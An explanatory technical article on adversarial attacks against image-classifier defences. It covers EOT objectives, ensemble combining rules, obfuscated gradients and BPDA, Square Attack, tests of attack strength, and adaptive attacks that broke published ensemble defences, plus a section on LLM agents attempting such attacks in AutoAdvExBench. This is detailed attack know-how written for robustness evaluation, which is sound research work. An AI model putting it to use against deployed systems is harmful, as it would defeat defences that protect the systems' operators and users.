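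When the order of transformations was the same for all draws within a step, the variance fell to 0.94 and the defence's accuracy under EOT fell from 70.8% to 51.4%. These results are for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255. Fixing the order biases each gradient estimate, but here the attacker gained more from the lower noise than they lost through the bias.

### The loss of the average and the average loss

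An attacker can average the members' predictions and compute one loss, or compute each member's loss and average those. Researchers have used the name EOT for both, but the two attacks follow different gradients. Take M members and two classes. If p_k is member k's probability for the correct class and g_k is the gradient of its lead, the cross-entropy gradients are

- **Loss of the average:** −Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k) g_k / Σ_k p_k
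- **Average loss:** −(1/M) Σ_k (1 − p_k) g_k

Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class. An attacker using the loss of the averaged probability descends along 0.09g_1 + 0.09g_2, which weights the members equally. An attacker using the average of the members' losses descends along 0.05g_1 + 0.45g_2, which gives the second member nine times as much weight as the first, although the second is already wrong.

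The table shows what happens if the leads have the slopes (1, 3) and (1, −3) from before and the attacker moves each pixel value by at most 0.5. Before the attack, the average probability of the correct class is 0.5.

| What the attacker follows | Change to the two pixel values | p_1 after the step | p_2 after the step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | −0.5, +0.5 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
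| Loss of the average | −0.5, 0 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Member 1 only | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

A step along the gradient of the members' average loss makes the first member more confident in the right answer. Using the loss of their average output works better, but attacking the first member alone works better still. The second member's probability for the right answer is already so low that reducing it further gains almost nothing, and the gradient at the starting point does not fully account for this.

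The average loss can also rise without changing the label. If three members assign probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.000001 to the correct class, their average loss is 4.61. A single ten-class network with that loss would always give the wrong label, but the members' average probability for the correct class is still 0.66, so the ensemble's label is correct.

Salman and colleagues explain that an attacker who maximises the average loss is searching for a picture that fools the underlying network despite the added noise, but needs one that fools the averaged classifier. They note that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues had tried the average loss against such classifiers and found it ineffective. Feng and colleagues recommend the loss of the average for randomised classifiers in general, at least with convex losses such as cross-entropy.

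Salman and colleagues point out that the estimated gradient of this loss is biased when the number of draws is finite, but it still gave their strongest attacks. The bias may matter little because the estimate is the average gradient of the correct class's probability, which is unbiased, divided by the average probability. That divisor is the same for every pixel value, so it cancels when the attacker takes signs or divides by the gradient's length.

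Sitawarin and colleagues compared the objectives on their transformation defence, using 800 steps and ten draws per step. Accuracy was 71.7% under the average loss, 65.1% under the loss of the average probability and 58.3% under the margin of the average logits. The difference between the first two results is poor evidence about the objectives because only the average-loss attack reordered the transformations for every draw, and reordering alone weakened that attack by 19 points in the test described above. The comparison between the other two is fairer, and the attack on logits was stronger even though the defence averages probabilities.

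The average is the wrong target for an attacker who has to fool every classifier in a group at once. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) points out that fooling the average does not guarantee fooling each classifier, and that the average's gradient still includes contributions from classifiers that already give a wrong label. It recommends using a weighted sum of the classifiers' losses, where each loss drops to zero once its classifier is wrong.

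### Averaging probabilities, logits or votes

The gradient also depends on how the defender combines the members. When the defender averages probabilities, each member's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by p_k(1 − p_k), where p_k is the probability that member k gives the correct class. This factor is tiny for very confident members. Suppose two members give the correct class a probability of 0.9999 and a third gives it 0.6. The third has about 2,400 times the weight of either of the others, yet reducing its probability to zero still leaves an average of 0.67. The gradient starts to reflect the other two members only when the third is about as confident in the wrong class as they are in the correct one. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) checks for this problem by removing the softmax and attacking the margin of each member's logits.

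In a two-class problem, averaging logits gives every member's lead (the correct class's logit minus the other's) the same weight, however confident the member is. It also lets one extreme member decide the result. Leads of −20, 3 and 3 average to −4.7, which gives the wrong label, even though the average probability of the correct class is 0.64 and two of the three members choose it.

A vote has no useful gradient, because the count stays constant until some member changes its label. According to *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020), attackers had usually replaced the vote with a sum of logits. This can mislead, because the sum can be wrong while the vote is right, as with the three leads above. Another option is to divide each member's logits by a small number such as 0.1 and apply softmax, which puts nearly all the probability on the top class but keeps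 some gradient.

Medians and sorting produce gradients that change abruptly, because the slope at any point comes from whichever member is in the middle. Suppose three members have leads of 1.0, 1.2 and 5, where the first two have slopes (1, 3) and (1, −3) and the third hardly changes. The median is 1.2, so the attacker follows the second member's slope. A sign step of 0.2 lowers that member's lead to 0.4 but raises the first member's to 1.4, which becomes the new median. The next step follows the first member's slope and lowers the median to 0.8. Every other step raises the median, so APGD would repeatedly halve its step size. Averaging the slopes over two steps gives (1, 0), and stepping against it lowers both leads. CrossMax, an ensemble rule that rescales the members' logits and takes a middle value for each class, produces gradients of this kind.

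In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) tested how much the combining rule matters by joining the same trained members in three ways. Their MORA attack ignores members that are already wrong and weights the others by how strongly the ensemble's lead responds to each member's lead. The attack on member 1 alone in the table above uses the same idea. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of five networks at an L-infinity budget of 0.01, about 2.6/255. DVERGE trains each member on adversarial images made for the others, and ADP trains the members to differ in the scores they give to wrong classes.

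| Ensemble | Combining rule | Clean | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | Probabilities | 92.4% | 54.6% | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| DVERGE | Votes | 92.2% | 44.3% | 39.2% | 34.5% |
| DVERGE | Logits | 92.3% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| ADP | Probabilities | 93.3% | 7.1% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| ADP | Votes | 93.1% | 12.4% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| ADP | Logits | 93.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

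Averaging probabilities appears to be the best rule for DVERGE under PGD, but under MORA it is ten points worse than averaging logits. Both rules use the same networks, so PGD's ranking reflects how hard the gradient is to follow under each rule. The DVERGE ensemble loses 15 points between PGD and MORA when it averages probabilities, but only one when it averages logits.

Across four defences and three ensemble sizes, averaging logits gave the highest accuracy under MORA in 10 of 12 cases. Yu, Gao and Xu found this surprising, because an attacker can defeat such an ensemble while most of its members are still right. For ADP the combining rule hardly matters, since accuracy is below 1% with all of them.

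## When does a gradient attack fail although adversarial images exist?

When a gradient attack finds no adversarial image, either none exists within the budget or the classifier's gradients do not lead the attack to one. Researchers call the second case gradient masking. It can develop during training, as it does in catastrophic overfitting. Athalye and colleagues introduced a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for masking caused by the design of the defence. For example, a defence that rounds every pixel value gives the attacker a gradient of zero, whatever the network has learned.

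### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Rounding errors can cause them, and so can operations with no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression. Calculations with a well-defined gradient can also cause them. For example, one method detects adversarial images by measuring how far an image's internal representation lies from its nearest neighbours among clean images. The gradient shows how to move relative to the current neighbours, but the neighbours can change as the image changes, and the direction is then wrong. The general remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces the faulty gradient with a usable one.

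Stochastic gradients come from defences that draw random numbers for each prediction, and the remedy is to average over many draws with EOT.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that put the picture through a long loop of calculations before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies together the slopes of all the rounds of the loop. If each of 100 rounds multiplies the gradient by 0.8, it shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size, and if each multiplies it by 1.2, it grows by a factor of about 80 million.

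The attacker can avoid such a loop by reparameterisation, which means searching only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged. Defense-GAN, a defence for MNIST, uses a generator, a network G that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. The defence searches for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to the input, then classifies G(z) in place of the input. Athalye and colleagues skipped this search and looked directly for a z that solves

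minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · (loss that is low when the classifier mislabels G(z))

Athalye and colleagues found an adversarial image for every picture. The perturbations were on average 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network. If Defense-GAN's search were perfect, it would return each of these images unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel it. The actual search is imprecise and changes the images slightly, which was enough to defeat this attack. Against the real defence, they had to use BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of pictures.

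### How BPDA works

Suppose a defence g rounds each pixel value to the nearest quarter and passes the result to a network f. For one pixel with the rounded value r, let the correct class's lead over its strongest rival be 0.5 − 4(r − 0.5). The pixel starts at 0.60, which rounds to 0.5, so the lead is 0.5. A tiny change to the pixel does not change r. The true slope is therefore zero, and PGD started there never moves the pixel. BPDA proceeds as follows:

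1. Run the picture through the whole defence, including the rounding. This gives r = 0.5.
2. Compute the slope of the network at the rounded picture, which is −4.
3. Pass this slope back to the original pixel as if the rounding step had a slope of 1. The attacker now estimates that raising the pixel lowers the lead.
4. Move the original pixel by one step and repeat.

After three steps of 0.01, the pixel is at 0.63, which rounds to 0.75. The lead is now −0.5, so the label is wrong, although the pixel changed by less than 8/255. Rounding helps the attacker in this example because it enlarges a change of 0.03 to 0.25.

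Treating the slope as 1 is reasonable whenever g returns roughly the picture it received, as denoising and compression do. In other cases, the attacker replaces g with a similar function that has useful slopes, but only on the backward pass. Thermometer encoding, for instance, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced entry k of a row with l entries by

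min( max(x − k/l, 0), 1 ),

which rises smoothly once x passes k/l. Using the replacement on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker, and against one defence completely ineffective. The attacker would then be attacking a different classifier and hoping that the images transfer. BPDA usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack, because each step follows a slightly wrong gradient.

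### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly. Because they tested every such defence instead of picking easy targets, the count is good evidence that obfuscated gradients were common.

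The table gives the results for each defence alone, even where its designers proposed combining it with adversarial training. The L-infinity budget is 0.031, about 8/255, except for cascade adversarial training, where it is 0.015. A dash means there is no directly comparable earlier figure.

| Defence | Gradients | Test set and norm | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
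| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the picture | Shattered | ImageNet, L2 | Over 60% | 0% |
| Detection by distance to neighbours | Shattered | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, L-infinity | 32.8% | 0% |
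| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, L2 | – | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Not obfuscated | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Not obfuscated | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 16% | 15% |

Obfuscation can also weaken adversarial training. A network with thermometer encoding and adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding achieves about 50%. The encoded network was trained on images from a weak attack, so it did not learn to resist strong ones.

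### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. Each compares the attack with something it ought to beat:

- **One step beats many.** An iterative attack can reach any image that a one-step attack reaches. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
- **An attack without the target's gradients beats a white-box attack.** The white-box attacker has all the same information and more, so the gradients must be misleading. Images transferred from another network reduced the accuracy of the 80% thermometer network to 67%.
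- **An unlimited budget leaves accuracy above zero.** With no limit, the attacker could replace the picture with one from another class. Against Defense-GAN, its designers' unlimited attack changed the label of at most 30% of pictures.
- **Random noise finds adversarial images that the gradient attack misses.** If 100,000 random samples include a harmful one, a working gradient should have led to it or to another.
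- **A larger budget does not help.** The larger region contains the smaller one, so accuracy cannot truly rise with the budget, as it appeared to for some of the ballot networks. It should fall substantially if the budget grows a lot.

The attacks being compared need similar amounts of computation. A gradient-free attack with 10,000 queries may beat ten steps of PGD simply because it searches for longer.

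The signs can reveal a faulty attack, but an attack may still be faulty when none of them appears. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise designers who treat the list as a sufficient test. Their counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

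Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Without noise, the network was 50.94% accurate under ten steps of PGD. A version with noise in its weights was 60.60% accurate under the same attack, but only 44.50% accurate when the attack averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise (EOT). All 16 noisy networks in the study, including six transformers, were more accurate than their noise-free counterparts under ordinary PGD but less accurate under PGD with EOT.

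The noise therefore added no robustness to these attacks, though it may not be the direct cause of the lower scores. The noisy networks were more accurate on clean pictures (82.02% compared with 78.12% in this example), so the lower scores may instead reflect a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' own checks for most of the five signs, but their results confirm that PGD was stronger than FGSM on the noisy networks.

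Such a defence could pass the checklist because noise weakens the gradient without making it useless, so more steps and larger budgets still help the attacker. The checklist reveals attacks that break down, but an attack that falls only 16 points short can pass every check. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the list, but warn that some masking could still escape it.

### Measuring masking by degree

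The checklist gives only yes-or-no answers. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, looked for a numerical measure of how misleading a network's gradients are. Two of the measures he tried worked best. One is the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, which Tramèr and colleagues had used on ImageNet networks. The other is the average cosine similarity between the perturbations at successive PGD steps, which is low if the attack keeps changing direction.

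The table shows some of his CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. Gradient clipping limits the size of weight updates during otherwise ordinary training. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter are published defences that change how the training images are made.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
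| FGSM training after catastrophic overfitting | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 0.12 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
| PGD training | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 |

Both measures take much less computation than AutoAttack, and Gomes found that they track the gap between accuracy under FGSM and under stronger attacks. But they depend on PGD finding a good direction. PGD missed adversarial images for about a third of the pictures on the Adversarial Interpolation network, yet that network scores far better than the overfitted one, on which PGD missed none. The similarity is also as low for an ordinary, undefended network as for the overfitted one. A low value shows that a single gradient is a poor guide, but PGD can still miss adversarial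 images when the value is moderate.

### Testing the attack on a breakable classifier

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack instead of the classifier. They modify the defence so that an adversarial image certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. For each test picture x, the procedure has five steps:

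1. Draw random pictures well inside the budget around x, and others exactly at its edge.
2. Pass all of them through the defended network up to its last layer, and record the values that reach that layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for x and the inner pictures and the other for the edge pictures. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this x.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones, because the size of the logits can itself cause an attack to fail.
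5. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from x.

Every edge picture is now an adversarial image for x, so a sound attack should succeed almost every time. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95% of test pictures. As a control, they draw random pictures, about as many as the attack uses queries. If random sampling succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy. The test gets harder with more inner pictures and easier with more edge pictures.

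Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks failed it for 11 of them. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11. One of the other two, by Anindya Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it found the planted images only 4% of the time. This was because a programming error let some layers keep updating their stored averages, which changed the network while the attack was running. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze these layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test every time and reduced the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

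The other unbroken defence used a detector to reject adversarial images, but its designers tested it with an attack that did not account for the detector. For such defences, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice, first planting images that the detector accepts and then images that it rejects, and the attack has to find both. The original attack scored 26% on the first run and 63% on the second. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 99% and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

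Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed pictures away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not reveal this because the new classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures. In the other, which evaluated Feature Scatter, random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

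Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they had broken their defences. A failure therefore means that a stronger attack probably exists, but the measured accuracy may still be close to the truth. For averaging defences, the new classifier has to keep the averaging step, or the test will miss any masking that the step causes. So for a defence with an ensemble of output layers, Zimmermann and colleagues trained an ensemble of new ones. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) later applied the test to a defence that combines internal layers and noisy copies of the picture. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, they found that the original attack passed only 60% of the time, which showed that the evaluation was weak.

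### Searching without gradients

An attacker can also avoid masked gradients by not using gradients at all. Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, needs only the scores that the classifier gives to each class. Its L-infinity version works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by the full budget ε at random.
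2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, set the perturbation in the whole square to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the change if the correct class's lead has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On ImageNet, the first covers 5% of the picture, about 50 by 50 pixels. Over a run of 10,000 queries, the attack halves this area eight times, ending with squares of about 3 by 3 pixels.

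Squares work well because the first layer of a convolutional network applies small square filters across the picture. A 3 by 3 filter fits inside a 6 by 6 square in 16 positions, but inside a 3 by 12 strip with the same number of pixels in only 10. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of pixels scattered at random.

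Square Attack makes large changes and compares scores directly, so a misleading slope at the current image does not affect it. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed this on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity perturbations. With an L2 budget of 2.5, the network's accuracy was 69.2% after one run of PGD, 36.0% after 100 runs from different starting points, and 2.4% after a single run of Square Attack. On another MNIST defence, PGD needed 10,000 restarts to reduce accuracy from 62.4% to 4.1%, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 6.1%.

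Square Attack still needs informative scores. If the defence returns only a count of votes, most squares leave the score unchanged. If the defence is random, the attack may keep a useless square because the score improved by chance.

### Can AI agents find the right attack?

Working out why an attack on a defence fails, and how to fix the attack, normally takes an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this work. An AI agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a perturbation budget, and may also receive the paper that describes the defence. To succeed, it must alter the pictures within the budget so that the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its clean accuracy.

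The benchmark has 51 implementations of real defences and 24 textbook ones. For the real defences, Carlini and colleagues narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 distinct defences with public code, but could get the defences from only 46 papers to run. The textbook ones come from a Google self-study course, which rewrote published defences to be as easy as possible to analyse.

The agent works in four stages. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it ran 31 of the 51 real defences, made 22 differentiable, completed an FGSM attack on 13, and extended the attack to PGD for 11. Many failures involved the problems that BPDA addresses. In one case, the model replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixel values. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the model never found the right correction.

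The table shows the percentage of defences that each agent broke. The results for Opus 4 and the ensemble come from the July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

| Agent | Textbook defences | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

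Part of the gap in success rates between textbook and real code comes from old software rather than gradients. In the earlier version of the study, no model broke any of the 16 real defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on real defences rises to 31%, still well below its 54% on textbook ones. A perfect score may also be impossible, because a defence that truly keeps more than half its clean accuracy under attack counts as a failure for the agent.

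These figures are from mid-2025, and current agents can probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that could run and revise their own experiments devised white-box language-model attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

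## Does averaging the predictions of several networks stop the attacks?

Averaging predictions makes a classifier less sensitive only to the extent that its members' gradients differ, and networks trained on the same pictures tend to be fooled by many of the same adversarial images. Early tests of ensembles still looked promising, partly because the attacks were poorly suited to ensembles.

### Ten networks with ordinary training

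In *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues proposed ensembles as a defence in their own right. They built four ensembles, each of which contained ten small convolutional networks and chose the class with the highest average probability. The networks in every ensemble started from different random weights. This was the only difference between the networks in the first ensemble, while those in the second also had slightly different designs. The third used bagging, which trains each network on its own random resample of the training set, containing about 63% of the original pictures, many of them repeated. For the fourth, they added Gaussian noise to the training pictures.

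They attacked each ensemble with FGSM and BIM, using either one member's loss gradient or the average of all ten members' gradients. They limited the perturbation to 0.03 for FGSM and to 0.02 for BIM, which took eight steps of 0.0025. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Attack and classifier | Random weights only | Different designs | Bagging | Training noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
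| No attack, single network | 79.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 71.6 |
| No attack, ensemble | 84.5 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 76.9 |
| FGSM, single network | 17.8 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 29.7 |
| FGSM, ensemble, one member's gradient | 45.4 | 43.4 | 47.9 | 61.0 |
| FGSM, ensemble, average gradient | 33.0 | 31.4 | 35.7 | 47.1 |
| BIM, single network | 11.9 | 11.4 | 12.8 | 30.8 |
| BIM, ensemble, one member's gradient | 52.3 | 52.6 | 56.2 | 67.4 |
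| BIM, ensemble, average gradient | 68.3 | 67.7 | 71.7 | 72.8 |

The ensembles were more accurate than single networks in every comparison, with and without an attack. But an attack that uses one member's gradient is a transfer attack on the other nine, so the results for that attack measure how well perturbations transfer between members of the ensemble.

The last row is the least reliable, although it appears to show the defence's best result. With BIM, the attacker who used all ten gradients did worse than the one who used a single gradient, even though the extra information should have helped. Strauss and colleagues suggested that the members' gradients point towards different local maxima and interfere with one another. The attack also followed the average of the members' losses, and its eight steps added up to exactly the perturbation budget. Both are familiar weaknesses that would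 make the interference worse.

The same problem affects the comparison with adversarial training. Under BIM, the bagged ensemble was 71.7% accurate and a single adversarially trained network 31.1%, but the ensemble's figure comes from the faulty average-gradient attack. The single network was also trained only on FGSM images, which often gives little protection against attacks with several steps.

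### Attacking every part at once

He, Wei and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), asked whether several weak defences make a strong one when combined. They adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack so that each perturbation had to defeat the whole combination, and compared the average L2 length of the perturbations with the length needed for simpler targets. They tested three combinations:

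- **Feature squeezing** runs one classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colour levels and a copy smoothed with a median filter. It rejects the picture if the three sets of probabilities differ too much.
- **Specialists plus a generalist** uses 21 networks for ten classes. One chooses among all the classes, and each of the other 20 chooses among a subset. Low average confidence marks a picture as adversarial.
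- **Three detectors**, which different researchers had designed separately, check the same picture. The system rejects the picture if any of them objects.

The joint attacks on feature squeezing and the specialists succeeded on every picture tested. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbations.

| Combination | Test set | Single undefended network | Strongest part alone | Whole combination |
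|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists plus a generalist | MNIST | 3.65 | – | 3.87 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The specialists increased the required perturbation by only 6%, even though the attacker had to fool the generalist and every specialist that covered the target class. The figure of 3.65 for a single network is higher than the 1.38 for feature squeezing because this attack had to produce a chosen label with very high confidence.

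The three detectors increased it by about 60%, but from a very low starting point. Transfer helps explain why they added so little. Images made to evade either of the two stronger detectors also evaded the weakest one more than 90% of the time and the other strong one about half the time.

On CIFAR-10, fooling the combined feature-squeezing defence took a smaller perturbation than fooling colour reduction alone. This is odd because a picture that gets past the combination usually has to fool the colour-reduced copy too, so the attack on colour reduction alone must have missed smaller perturbations. Rounding the colours removes the gradient, so He and colleagues tried many random starting points and checked whether the rounded picture fooled the classifier.

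They describe all these perturbations as small. That is fair for CIFAR-10, but 4.76 is nearly twice the L2 budget of 2.5 that Andriushchenko and colleagues used on MNIST. The attack would therefore have failed on some of the MNIST pictures under that budget.

Feature squeezing resembles ensembles in which each member receives a differently transformed picture. Any robustness could come from the transformations or from having several members. The MNIST results suggest that the transformation mattered more. Reducing the picture to black and white lengthened the perturbation by 2.48, and adding the other parts lengthened it by only another 0.90. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) studied this question using adaptive attacks and controlled experiments on different types of transformation. It concluded that transformation-based ensembles do not provide the expected robustness.

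### Training the members to differ

If members trained in the ordinary way share too many adversarial images, the defender can add a term to the training loss that rewards differences between them. The four best-known methods reward different kinds of difference.

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), by Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, concerns the probabilities that members give to wrong classes. It trains all the members together to minimise

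Σ_k L_k − α · H − β · log D

L_k is member k's cross-entropy loss, and H is the entropy of the average prediction, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. D measures diversity. To compute it, the program removes the correct class from each member's list of probabilities, rescales what remains to length 1 and takes the squared volume that the resulting vectors span. For two members, D is 1 minus the squared cosine similarity. If one member assigns the probabilities (0.2, 0.1, 0) to three wrong classes and the other assigns (0.1, 0.2, 0), the cosine similarity is 0.8 and D is 0.36. D is 0 when the two lists are identical and 1 when no wrong class gets probability from both members.

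Members whose second choices differ should move towards different wrong classes under attack, which should make it harder for any one wrong class to overtake the correct one in the average. The entropy term is necessary because D depends only on the relative sizes of the wrong-class probabilities, so members could reach D = 1 while giving those classes almost no probability. For three members, ten classes and α = 2, the formula of Pang and colleagues for the ideal solution gives each member a probability of about 0.59 on the correct class and about 0.14 on each of three wrong classes that no other member uses.

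On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, ADP raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 23.4% to 48.4%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. With the entropy term alone, accuracy under attack reached 43.2%, about four-fifths of the gain. The entropy term also made the members' predictions more diverse, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of diversity from that of lower confidence.

Gradient alignment loss (GAL), by Kariyappa and Qureshi, penalises members whose loss gradients point in similar directions:

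GAL = log Σ_{a<b} exp( cos(∇_x L_a, ∇_x L_b) )

The sum runs over all pairs of members, and the exponential gives the most similar pair the most influence. The networks use leaky ReLU units, which always pass on some gradient, because ordinary ReLU units produce many zeros, which weaken the penalty.

In a transfer test on CIFAR-10, the attacker ran a momentum attack on a separate ensemble of the same design. At a budget of 0.03, GAL raised the accuracy of five ResNet-20 networks under attack from 10.2% to 50.0%, but at 0.09 only from 6.3% to 11.7%. GAL also lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.9% to 84.0%.

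GAL can also hide the ensemble's gradient from a white-box attacker, because five gradients of equal length sum to zero if every pair has a cosine similarity of −0.25. TRS keeps the penalty on similar gradients and adds a penalty on the roughness of each member's loss, so that gradients that differ at one image also differ at nearby images.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, argued that neither ADP nor GAL measures the weakness that members share. Their method makes that weakness visible in an image and trains on it. Take a picture x of a cat and an unrelated picture x_s of a truck. For member i, the program looks for the image z that solves

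minimise ‖h_i(z) − h_i(x)‖² subject to ‖z − x_s‖_∞ ≤ ε

where h_i is the output of one of the member's hidden layers. The result still looks like the truck, but member i's hidden layer responds to it much as it responds to the cat. Every other member then trains to label the image "truck". The members take turns, so each one learns to ignore the faint patterns that mislead the others.

This differs from adversarial training because no member trains on images made against itself. A member can keep relying on faint patterns as long as the other members rely on different ones, which helps preserve clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues reported that DVERGE almost eliminated the transfer of attacks between members. They designed it mainly to resist attackers who cannot see the ensemble's weights.

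### What better attacks found

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and weakened all of them. Nearly all the defences' designers had tried some form of adaptive attack themselves. Three of the defences combine several networks, and a fourth averages outputs over altered pictures. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for these four under L-infinity budgets.

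| Defence | What it combines | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Average of three networks | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| Error-correcting codes | Networks that each answer a different yes-or-no question | 57% at 0.031 | Under 5% at 0.031 |
| EMPIR | Vote of three networks with different numerical precision | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Mixup Inference | Average over blends of the picture with other pictures | About 57% at 8/255 | 43.9% at 8/255 |

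ADP failed against a properly tuned version of the attack that its designers had used. They had run the attack for ten steps, each one tenth of the budget, which was too few to move a pixel value from one edge of the permitted range to the other. This may explain why PGD, which starts at a random point, was slightly less effective than BIM.

Tramèr and colleagues tripled the attack's step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell further to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three random starts. They then switched to the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from a heavily altered picture that the ensemble already mislabels and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Accuracy fell to 5%, and repeated runs on the pictures still classified correctly brought it to zero.

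The ensemble based on error-correcting codes gives each class its own list of yes-or-no answers and chooses the class whose list is closest to the networks' outputs. Its designers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guessing. A chain of sigmoid, logarithm and softmax operations had produced severe rounding errors, though the designers had taken the falling accuracy as a sign that gradients were not masked. Removing the unnecessary operations and using the logit margin reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 to below 20%. Aiming the attack at each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts for each, reduced it to under 5%.

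Tramèr and colleagues attacked EMPIR by replacing its majority vote with a crude substitute, the average of the three networks' probabilities. They expected to need something better, but the average was enough. The true drop in accuracy is larger than the table shows, because the new attack used less than a third of the original perturbation budget.

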